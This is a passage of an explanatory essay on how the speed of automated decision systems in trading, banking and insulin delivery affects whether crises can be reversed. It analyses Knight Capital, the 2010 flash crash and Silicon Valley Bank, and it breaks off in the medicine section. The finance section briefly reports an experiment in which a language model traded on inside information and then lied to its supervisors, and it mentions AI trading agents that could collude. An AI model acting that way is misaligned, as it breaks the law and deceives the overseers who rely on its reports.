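# Automated decision systems in finance, medicine and security, and why their speed makes crises hard to reverse

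## What automated decision systems do and what it takes to reverse a crisis

An automated decision system is software that turns data into a decision and carries it out, or triggers it, without a person approving each case. Banks use these systems to block suspicious payments, hospitals use them to adjust the flow of a drug, and companies use them to disconnect infected laptops from the network. The software can be simple. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains which federal systems the directive applies to, covers everything from fixed rules to advanced AI. Its definition is wider than the one above because it also includes software that only assists an official, for instance by producing a score or a summary.

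These systems are ordinary, and most of their decisions cause no trouble. But when one goes wrong across thousands of cases, people have to notice the problem, agree on what to do, stop the system and repair the damage. Since at least 1960, people have suspected that the speed of these systems is what makes this so hard. There are other explanations, which suggest different remedies.

### Three degrees of automation

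At the lowest level of automation, the system gives advice. For example, a calculator suggests an insulin dose, and the patient decides whether to inject it. At the next level, the system acts unless a person objects, as when a computer shows a notice that it will restart in fifteen minutes, with a button to postpone. At the highest level, the system acts alone, and people learn what it decided only if they check afterwards.

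Engineers have divided the scale further, into as many as ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, treat the level as a separate choice for each function of a system, and they point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A doctor who checks a recommended dose is doing a different job from one who calculates it. If she never overrules the recommendation, the system is in practice operating at a higher level of automation.

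The middle degree, a right to object, is fragile too. It is useful only if the system waits longer than a person needs to notice, think and press the button. *How to Make Money in Microseconds*, a 2011 London Review of Books essay on automated share trading, puts the fastest human reaction to a sudden sound at about 140 milliseconds. One London trading platform could by then process an order in 124 microseconds, so more than a thousand orders could go through, one after another, before a person could react even to a sound.

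Three everyday systems sit at or near the top of the scale. In finance, an order router takes a customer's instruction to buy or sell shares and picks the venue to send it to. US regulators require brokers to look for the most favourable price, and in 2011 there were about 50 venues. In medicine, some insulin pumps set their own dose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program predicts how the level will change, and the pump delivers more or less insulin while the wearer sleeps. In security, endpoint protection (the software that scans a company's laptops and servers for malicious programs) fetches new detection rules from its maker and applies them without human approval.

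Errors spread further in some of these three fields than in others. A bad sensor in one pump endangers one wearer, while a bad file from a security vendor can reach every customer within hours. The bad file is an example of a common fault, an error that affects many users at once because they share a model, a supplier or an update.

### What speed buys

Organisations have good reasons to want faster decisions. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg described the gains from faster computing. Some are gains in productivity, such as handling more cases per hour. Others appear only when a system passes a certain threshold of speed. An airbag controller has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and one that took a second would be useless. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them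 only because detection, transmission and reaction together take less time than the wave takes to arrive.

Automation has made share trading cheaper. Twenty years before the London Review of Books essay, the gap between the prices at which a human dealer would buy and sell a share was sometimes as much as 25 cents. By 2011 it was often a single cent, which saved pension funds and other big investors a lot of money. The essay found the evidence on whether automated trading had made prices more volatile inconclusive, though if anything it suggested they had become less so.

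Competition also pushes firms toward faster systems. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond lead in trading is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Where the fastest firm takes most of the gains, a firm that slows down alone mostly loses business to its rivals. In security, a slower system can be more dangerous, because a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine can keep spreading while a committee decides whether to approve the update that blocks it.

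### Detect, decide, halt, repair

Suppose the order router develops a fault and starts buying at absurd prices. The detection delay is the time from the start of the fault until a person or monitoring program detects it. People then have to find out what is wrong, choose a response, and get permission from whoever has the power to switch off a system that earns money. The halt then stops the system from making further decisions. Reaction time runs from detection until the halt takes effect, so it includes the time spent on diagnosis and getting permission. Repair is the last stage, and often the longest. It means finding the decisions the system got wrong and correcting them, or compensating the people they hurt.

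*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same list. It defines control as having someone who can spot serious trouble, challenge the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what it did, and who would face consequences for failing to act. Its second step is to challenge the decision, whereas the second step in the list above is to diagnose the problem. A technician may know exactly what is wrong but lack the standing to say so. The paper therefore separates technical control, which is whether anyone can stop the machine, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to order the stop. It argues from definitions and historical precedent, but it identifies a part of reaction time that faster computers will not shorten.

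A halt leaves past decisions in place. After the router stops, customers still hold the shares they bought at the wrong price. Insulin already under the skin keeps lowering the wearer's glucose for hours after the pump stops, and a withdrawn security update stays on the machines that installed it. A reversal is a halt followed by a repair that restores, as far as possible, the state before the fault. How much people can restore depends on the kind of decision. An exchange can cancel trades that it judges clearly erroneous, but a delivered insulin dose is an irreversible commit, a single action that people cannot take back once the system has performed it. A patient who notices in time can still eat some sugar to counter the dose.

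The escape time runs from the start of the fault until the harm is too great for anyone to contain. A halt comes in time only if the detection delay and reaction time together are shorter than the escape time.

### Tight coupling

The best-known name for this squeeze is "tight coupling", which the sociologist Charles Perrow gave it after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal*, he describes a tightly coupled process as one in which the steps cannot wait, their order is fixed, and only one method reaches the goal. Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack, and the only buffers and substitutes are those that designers planned in advance. In a loosely coupled process, people can delay a step, change the order or improvise. Perrow's example is a university, which can find a stand-in for an absent teacher and retract or postpone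 a mistaken decision.

His second variable is complexity, meaning that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. In the London Review of Books essay's crude but useful summary, people need time to work out what has gone wrong in a complex system, but do not have it if the system is also tightly coupled. In terms of the stages above, complexity lengthens the decision and tight coupling brings the escape time closer.

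At Three Mile Island, the instruments gave the operators correct but misleading readings, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, which made the accident worse. Over half the core melted, and in Perrow's account all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and reacting faster would not have corrected that.

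Perrow counted banking and financial systems, weapon systems and hospitals among the places where his theory applies. *Normal Accidents*, an entry by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, applies it more narrowly. It describes tightly coupled processes as ones that people must complete within a certain period once they have begun. Among health care organisations, it counts only hospitals as tightly coupled, although many others are complex enough for the theory to apply.

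The same idea applies when a system makes decisions for a whole population at once. When officials decide cases one by one, the queue acts as a buffer, because complaints about the first cases can arrive before the last are decided. Suppose a benefits office adopts a wrong rule and learns of it from the first appeals, four weeks later. At 50 cases a day, the staff have about 1,000 files to reopen, and the claimants still in the queue are unaffected. If a program applies the same rule to 300,000 claimants on the first night, the appeals arrive just as soon, but every case has already been decided and there are 300 times as many to reopen. The buffer is gone, even though no individual decision is more urgent than before. A staged rollout restores some of this buffer by applying a change to a small group first and extending it only if no fault appears.

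Perrow's larger theory should be treated with more caution than this part of it. He held that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. *How to Make Money in Microseconds* says that nobody had tested the theory very systematically, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper on system safety, calls it "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what engineers can do. Perrow classed Chernobyl and Bhopal as avoidable blunders, and he thought inevitable accidents were far less common than simple component failures. He also wrote that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible. Coupling is therefore partly a design choice, though Perrow notes that a process may need tight coupling to reach its highest throughput and lowest cost.

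### The claim about speed, and its rivals

The claim to test is that automated systems make crises hard to reverse because they act faster than people can respond. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) had already made this claim in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*. He argued that people may understand a machine's workings only long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to what he sees. Wiener described machinery "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". That phrase combines three things that can occur separately: the action is fast, nobody can undo it, and nobody has the information needed to intervene.

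Sandberg distinguishes three ways fast systems escape control. The people or programs in charge may be unable to follow the state of the system, or work out a response, quickly enough. Each part may work well while the system as a whole misbehaves, because fast, dense interactions among the parts produce behavior nobody designed. Or the parts may get out of sync and fail to act together when they must. Feedback makes these problems worse, since easier and faster reactions remove the friction that used to slow disturbances down.

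Sandberg's best illustration is an empire that cannot hold a province because news of a rebellion and the march of the troops together take longer than the rebels need to dig in. The outcome depends on the gap between the two speeds. Faster troops would close it, and Sandberg stresses that a controller that becomes quick enough can make an unstable process stable. If the controller and the process speed up equally, nothing changes. The claim can therefore only be that speed does harm where decisions have accelerated and the means of checking and correcting them have not. Sandberg's paper is conceptual and contains no data on actual failures, so it does not show how often this gap is the reason people fail to regain control.

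One way to judge whether speed made a crisis hard to reverse is to imagine the same fault in a system running ten times slower, with the same people watching. If they would catch it in time, speed was the obstacle, but often the answer is less clear.

The first rival explanation to speed is late discovery. Wiener gives an example, though he doesn't label it as one, in which a factory programmed for maximum output fills its warehouse with unsaleable bottles. The owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is ample time to stop a production line. A slower factory would have left him with fewer unsold bottles, but he would have discovered the problem just as late. Sandberg makes a related point about software. Fast systems reveal their internal bugs quickly, but faults that appear only when the software interacts with people or the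 outside world can take a long time to surface, however fast the processor.

Three Mile Island also had a discovery problem. After a similar accident at an Ohio plant in September 1977, an engineer at the reactor's builder warned colleagues that operators should not cut back the cooling water too early. The warning drifted between departments, and the firm sent it to all the plants with this equipment only after the Three Mile Island accident, nineteen months after the engineer first wrote it down. Almost nothing spread quickly between plants, even though a disturbance spread fast inside each one. Perrow concluded in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that loose coupling "muffles warnings". Adding slack everywhere would therefore not be a cure either.

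Dependence on an automated system can also make a crisis hard to reverse, even when speed is not the problem. The people in charge may know what is wrong and be able to switch the system off, but not dare to because too much relies on it. Someone wearing a faulty insulin pump still needs insulin from somewhere. An office that let its clerks go years ago has no manual process to return to, and running the software at a tenth of the speed would not help. A crisis that seems to result from too little time may therefore result from too few alternatives. Perrow's description of tight coupling already includes some of this, since "only one method" and "few substitutes" refer to alternatives rather than time.

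Finally, some harm is irreversible regardless of how quickly it happens. An injection of the wrong drug is just as final when a nurse gives it slowly as when a pump delivers it instantly. Speed can affect how many such errors occur before someone halts them, but more time afterwards will not undo any of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people have meaningful control over such decisions only if they can prevent or constrain them before the consequences become irreversible.

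## Finance: trading faults and bank runs that outpace the response

Exchanges record trading to the second, so finance is a good field in which to ask whether people would have coped with a fault if it had run at a tenth of the speed. In one of the best-documented cases, the people involved probably would have. But they had also overlooked a warning that arrived an hour and a half before the first bad trade, and a slower system would not have helped them notice it.

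### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about ten per cent of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order router bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had asked for. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm.

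The router split each customer's order (the parent) into smaller child orders and sent them to different trading venues. One of its functions, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped the child orders once they had filled the parent. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If activated after that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent had been filled.

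In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing a new scheme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote code for the scheme that was meant to replace Power Peg, but reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. From 27 July, staff copied the new code onto the router's eight servers in stages over several days. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The staged rollout gave no protection because the scheme did not open until 1 August, so there were no live orders to reveal the mistake during the early stages.

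Seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million executions. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back.

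Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, over 45 minutes. The final loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it unwound the positions after the halt. Other traders were also affected. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account that temporarily held trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not tell where these were coming from. The monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits it was meant to help enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. No program enforced the account's $2 million limit. At the average rate the unwanted positions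 grew that morning, they would have passed that limit in less than a second.

Most of the 45 minutes was therefore reaction time, much of it spent on diagnosis. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because Power Peg was still on those servers, and new orders now triggered it there too. The SEC did not establish how much of the loss came from this step.

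Knight had an earlier chance to catch the problem. From 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 automated emails containing the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had 89 minutes to find the fault before the first bad trade, about twice as long as the crisis lasted.

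John Allspaw, who works in web engineering, warned in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* against reading the SEC order as a list of blunders. He pointed out that the SEC's job was to compare what Knight did with what the rules required, which does not explain why people acted as they did. Saying that someone should have checked the eighth server only describes something that did not happen. He also asked whether readers would think Knight's precautions so poor if the same fault had cost it $1,000. As for the emails, engineers everywhere receive automated messages they treat as background noise, and the important ones stand out only afterwards.

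The warning is fair, and it weakens the emails as evidence that Knight could easily have prevented the loss. But Allspaw's remarks on the attempted fix strengthen the case against speed. He observed that engineers who run into trouble just after releasing new code will naturally go back to the last version that worked. That was a reasonable first guess at Knight, but it was wrong. People often diagnose faults by trying things. A wrong guess does little harm in a slow system, but Knight lost about $10 million for each minute spent on one.

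At a tenth of the speed, the same loss would have taken seven and a half hours, which is longer than the US trading day. The technicians could have made several wrong guesses and still stopped the router before most of the money was lost. Speed explains the size of the loss much better than it explains the fault, which had been in the code for seven years. The SEC also described a missed lesson from October 2011, when a Knight trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

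### The selling program of 6 May 2010

Two years before Knight's router malfunctioned, a program that worked exactly as its owner had set it helped send the whole US stock market into a brief collapse. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated with the SEC, and their staffs took nearly five months to publish *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

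Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts that day. The main share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, dropped another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The sharpest early fall was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company had begun selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

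The company used an algorithm that sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, a rule quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the rule took no account of price or time. Such a rule is sensible if heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any moment. They bought contracts from the algorithm and resold them, often to each other. Each resale added to the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

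A simplified calculation shows when this gets out of hand. Suppose that other traders exchange B contracts a minute on their own account, that the algorithm sells S contracts in the current minute, and that each of these changes hands k times before someone keeps it. In the next minute the algorithm will sell

S(next) = 0.09 × (B + k × S).

With B at 10,000 and k at 1, sales settle at just under 1,000 contracts a minute. With k at 5, they settle at about 1,640. If k is above about 11 (1 divided by 0.09), the algorithm sells more every minute until it runs out of contracts or buyers. In the real market, k changed from minute to minute and other investors were selling too. But the loop can occur without faulty code or panic. Trading records suggest that high-frequency traders behaved during the plunge much as they had on the three days before.

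By 2:45:28 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders in the E-Mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. Buy orders for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, also fell to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's number, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

At that moment an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased during the pause and more buyers came in, according to the official report, as quoted by Drum (2010). When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and soon began to rise. The fund company's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

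The five-second halt in Chicago was too short for anyone to work out what was wrong with the market, and the explanation came only in September. But the halt took effect without waiting for a diagnosis, whereas staff at Knight held off disconnecting the router while they looked for the cause. The halt may not fully explain the recovery, since prices that low might have attracted buyers anyway. It also did not protect individual shares. As prices swung sharply, many trading firms' systems stopped automatically, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to resume. Meanwhile, some shares had hardly any buyers and traded at absurd prices. Most prices were back to sensible levels by about 3 p.m., and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

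The CFTC and SEC report describes a sale of similar size that the same fund company had carried out within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that also took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The market was calmer on the earlier occasion and the method differed in more than its pace, but the comparison suggests that the market could absorb an order this big if it came slowly enough.

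The speed of the crash troubled Drum, a political blogger, but he also thought the market was not very stable to begin with if one $4 billion order could empty it of buyers on a day when traders were already nervous. The evidence does not rule out this rival explanation. A rule that slowed large sellers would have helped on 6 May, but it would not have brought in the missing buyers.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

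Share prices can recover once buyers return, but a bank that cannot pay its depositors has to close. There is therefore a much firmer limit on the time available to stop a bank run.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise new capital. On Thursday, customers withdrew about $42 billion, around a quarter of the bank's deposits. The bank expected customers to request about $100 billion more on Friday, and California's banking regulator closed the bank that day.

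The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, makes emergency loans to banks in this position against good collateral, and Silicon Valley Bank owned many government-backed bonds. But a bank must pledge bonds to the Federal Reserve before borrowing against them. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that Silicon Valley Bank had pledged few, had not tested the procedure, and could not quickly move bonds from the firms and lenders holding them. Each transfer required staff at several institutions and relied on payment systems that close at night. A bank that had pledged the bonds a month earlier could have borrowed within hours.

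Phones contributed to what people often call a digital bank run. A finance director could move a company's cash in minutes without queuing at a branch, and a worried message could reach hundreds of founders at once. But the kind of depositor mattered at least as much. About 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were above the federal insurance limit, many of the customers were companies backed by the same venture capital investors, and some of those investors told their companies to withdraw their money. Large uninsured depositors who talk to one another have strong reason to withdraw together, whatever technology they use.

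In the 2023 bank run, customers decided to withdraw their money, and software only carried out the transfers. The run is therefore good evidence that fast payments can outpace a slow rescue, but very weak evidence about the effects of automated decisions. If the payments had taken ten times as long, the bank might have had time to pledge its bonds, but it would still have had the losses that frightened its customers.

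An AI agent with access to a bank account could also decide for the customer whether to withdraw money. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led the 2023 review, warned on 16 November 2026 that such agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

### A model of running and staying

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models what might happen if AI systems made these decisions. In the model, each investor chooses either to run (sell assets or withdraw money) or to stay. The financial system's strength, θ, is the share of investors who would have to run to cause a crisis. If θ is 0.4, a crisis occurs when 40 per cent of them run.

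Someone who runs gets nothing and loses nothing. Someone who stays pays a cost c and receives b if there is no crisis. Suppose that c is 3 and b is 10, so that staying earns 7 in calm conditions and loses 3 in a crisis. Investors see only a blurred signal of θ, and they do not know what the others will do. The investor on the borderline treats every possible share of runners, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then simply θ, and the expected gain from staying is 10θ − 3. This is zero when θ is 0.3. In general the tipping point is

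θ* = c / b.

If the system is stronger than this, it holds. If it is weaker, investors run and it fails.

Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI systems read the signal more accurately than people do. Suppose a small shock lowers θ from 0.6 to 0.35. Some human investors may misread it as below 0.3 and leave without good reason, whereas accurate AI investors all stay and the shock fades. If a larger shock lowers θ to 0.25, some humans would misread that too and stay, but accurate AI investors all leave. The tipping point is the same, but nobody stays by mistake and softens the outcome. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to calm everyday markets and make the rare crisis more severe.

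Shared information adds to the danger, because investors who rely mostly on the same data can guess what the others have concluded. The same news can then lead to calm or to a run, depending on what investors expect each other to do. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI systems are prone to this because they have similar designs and learn from similar data, much of it sold by a few vendors such as Bloomberg and S&P Global. This resembles the common fault described for faulty updates, but it can happen even if none of the systems is faulty.

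Speed enters the model separately. People who try to run succeed only with probability p, because they may be too slow, while AI investors always succeed. If μ is the share of investors that are AI systems, the tipping point becomes

θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ].

The table shows the result when c/b is 0.3. A higher number means that stronger systems can break.

| Share of AI investors | Human withdrawals succeed half the time | Human withdrawals succeed nine times in ten |
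|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Half | 0.225 | 0.285 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Replacing everyone with AI agents doubles the tipping point where people struggle to withdraw their money, but barely changes it where they already succeed nine times in ten. This follows from Danielsson and Uthemann's formula, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves. It bears on Silicon Valley Bank, where phones had already removed most of the difficulty of withdrawing. By making withdrawals easier, AI agents would add more danger in places where withdrawing is still slow.

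The model also represents speed only as a better chance of getting out, so it cannot show whether a crisis would take a week or an hour. The paper's claim that events which took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours rests on a more general argument about competition. Whoever sells first gets the best price and whoever sells last may go bankrupt, so every firm wants the fastest system. The paper also argues that AI is likely to be least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis unfolds differently and an AI system cannot learn from past data how politicians and regulators will react to a situation they have never faced.

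Danielsson and Uthemann's main remedy is emergency central bank lending that starts automatically, on terms announced in advance, so that the rescue is as fast as the run. Central banks usually prefer to decide case by case whether to lend. The two expect automatic lending to help even before anyone uses it. If every AI system factors in that the central bank will step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount, no strategy that pays off only after a deeper fall is worth following.

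They also want direct links between the authorities' AI and the firms' AI. A regulator considering an intervention could ask the firms' systems how they would respond, combine the answers, adjust the plan and ask again. The Bank of England has run a two-round exercise of this kind with people at the firms. The authors think AI could do it much faster, with more rounds and less work for the firms.

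Automatic lending is itself an automated decision system, and it would pay out large sums before anyone had checked whether the trigger was genuine. It would also have done little for Silicon Valley Bank unless the bank had pledged its bonds beforehand. The links depend on truthful answers, and a regulator could not simply believe what a system said it would do in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves describe an experiment in which researchers told a language model to make profits and obey securities law, and the model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its supervisors.

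### Simulated runs

The model treats AI as a single kind of rational investor. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, four economists, including Anand and Kazinnik, tested two real kinds of AI in a simulated run on a mutual fund and found that they behaved very differently. Independent AI investors decided repeatedly whether to redeem their shares or keep them. As with a bank, investors had reason to leave if the fund's investments were weak or if they expected others to leave.

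Some of the investors were Q-learning programs. Such a program starts with no information, tries each action, and keeps a running score of how well each has paid. In the simulation, all of these programs ended up redeeming, even when the fund was healthy and there was no good reason to leave. The economists attribute this to what psychologists call the hot stove effect. A cat that has burned itself on a hot stove also avoids cold ones, so it never learns that they are safe. Similarly, a program that loses money early on by staying in the fund stops choosing to stay, so it gathers no further evidence that could correct the low score.

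The other investors were large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They never redeemed when the fund was strong. When its condition was middling, some redeemed and others stayed. Their behavior became hard to predict because, according to Mint's *Recall Black Monday?*, each model made its own prediction of what the others would do.

These results fit only part of Danielsson and Uthemann's account. The language models steadied the fund in good conditions, as the theory predicts, but they did not move together when conditions worsened. The Q-learning programs did move together, but they sold when they should not have, so they would not have calmed a small shock. They failed because of what they learned, not how fast they acted, and would have learned the same bad habit more slowly if they had decided once a week instead of once a second. The game is also highly simplified, and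 a firm that tested its software before using it would presumably notice a program that always sells. The simulation is better evidence that the choice of AI matters than that any particular run is likely.

### How much firms let AI decide

Regulators have worried about trading agents for some time, while also reporting that firms make little use of them. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England committee that oversees financial stability, has done both. In May 2024 he warned that "deep trading agents", AI systems that their own traders might not fully understand, could collude or worsen market swings (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at present, though herding was a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was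 again warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

These statements are compatible because the reassurance was about how firms used AI in 2025, while the warnings are about what could happen if they gave it more authority. The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, made the same distinction in June 2026, saying that firms were using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research but that this could change quickly. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* also quotes her as saying that a human check on every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic".

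The best figures come from a survey that the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent had given an agent broad autonomy. In November 2026, the Bank's committee judged that firms still made limited use of such agents in the functions most important to the financial system.

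Figures from the European Union are similar. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited a survey in which 5 per cent of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over trades or investment recommendations (*Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, The Brussels Times).

Anand and colleagues cite a much larger number, an estimate that trading algorithms based on machine learning account for 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets. This estimate counts trades, including those made by programs with a narrow job, such as splitting up an order that a person has already decided to place, whereas the surveys count firms according to how much they let an agent decide. Neither number shows how much money autonomous agents control. If the 2 per cent of firms with broadly autonomous agents included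 a few very large ones, the danger would be greater than the percentage suggests.

There is no documented case of AI agents causing a market crash or a bank run, and the evidence that they would herd comes from models and simulations. The Bank of England is trying to gather better evidence through Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation owned by central banks) in which AI agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets. Breeden has said that officials are also considering whether markets need kill switches for faulty AI. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potentially serious harm.

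The danger to ordinary bank deposits looks less immediate than Barr's warning might suggest. Technical obstacles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that agents will withdraw consumers' money from banks on a large scale any time soon, according to *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026). Most people do not move their savings even when another bank pays more, and an agent can act only for customers who have given it permission. Some banks have also restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, Business Quarter reported. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, such restrictions would lower an AI investor's chance of getting out, which would in turn lower the tipping point. They would also stop a customer's agent from moving money when there is good reason to.

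## Medicine: decisions made in seconds and errors found after months

When Knight Capital's router failed, staff saw the unwanted positions on their screens within minutes. Medical systems can decide just as fast, but their results take much longer to appear. A wearer's glucose takes hours to respond to a dose that an insulin pump calculates in a fraction of a second. A hospital program can score every patient four times an hour, but researchers may need years to find out whether the scores help anyone.

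Hospital staff knew at once that something was wrong when the CrowdStrike security update of July 2024 crashed their computers. Failures are harder to notice when a system keeps running and produces doses, scores and letters that look normal.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood and into the body's cells. An automated delivery system supplies it in small doses, typically one every five minutes. A program sets the doses from a sensor's glucose readings, allowing for earlier insulin that has not yet taken effect, and a pump pushes them through a thin tube into the tissue under the skin. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G can also suspend delivery when glucose falls below a set limit, or when the program predicts that it will, according to the device description on the recall site PlainRecalls (2026).

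After an insulin pump suspends delivery, earlier doses keep working because insulin moves slowly from under the skin into the blood. The fast-acting types that pumps use are strongest one to two hours after delivery and keep working for about four or five hours.

Suppose that one unit of insulin lowers a wearer's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and that a faulty sensor shows 250 when the true level is a healthy 110. The program gives 2.8 units to bring 250 down to 110. An hour later the wearer feels shaky and stops the pump. By then about a quarter of the insulin has acted and glucose is down to 75. The remaining 2.1 units could lower it by another 105, more than the 75 that is left. The liver would release some glucose in response, but the wearer needs sugar quickly. Stopping the pump ten minutes after the dose would not have helped, because the insulin was already in the body.

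Automated insulin systems limit each dose and spread a correction over many small ones. Speed is useful here because a program that checks glucose every five minutes can stop after a few wrong doses if the readings return to normal, whereas one that acted once an hour would have to give more insulin each time.

A recall in the spring of 2026 involved the opposite fault, too little insulin. The American company Insulet makes the Omnipod 5, a small pump called a pod that sticks to the skin and is replaced about every three days. Manufacturing damage had left some pods with a small tear in the internal tube, so insulin leaked inside the pod instead of reaching the wearer. RegDataLab's *Z-1797-2026* (2026), a copy of the official record, lists 1,240,115 recalled pods from 49 production lots. Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April, according to *Insulin Pump Recall*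 (2026), a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

Some wearers got an alarm telling them to remove the pod, but others got none. A pump can measure how much insulin it has released, but not how much has reached the body. When glucose rises, the program makes the pump release more insulin, and that leaks too. The system may eventually alert the wearer that it has reached a limit on automatic delivery. Until then, the fault looks like high glucose from some other cause, which is common in people with diabetes. If the leak continues, the lack of insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

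Insulet wrote to customers on 12 March, and the FDA issued a public alert six days later. On 10 April the company added lots to the list and said that wearers might not be able to detect the defect. A wearer whose pods came from one of the added lots could have checked the list in March, found nothing, and used about nine more pods before the second letter. On 29 April the FDA confirmed that this was a Class I recall, its most serious type. The notice doesn't include the date of the first complaints, so the full delay in detecting the defect is not public.

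An earlier recall gives a better idea of how much harm can build up before customers hear of a fault. Some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors gave readings that were too low, which could lead people to skip insulin they needed or eat too much carbohydrate. Abbott wrote to customers on 24 November 2025. Ten days earlier, it had already reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA alert reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *Glucose Monitor Sensor Issue from Abbott Diabetes Care*. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026, so more than four-fifths of those injuries happened before the letter went out.

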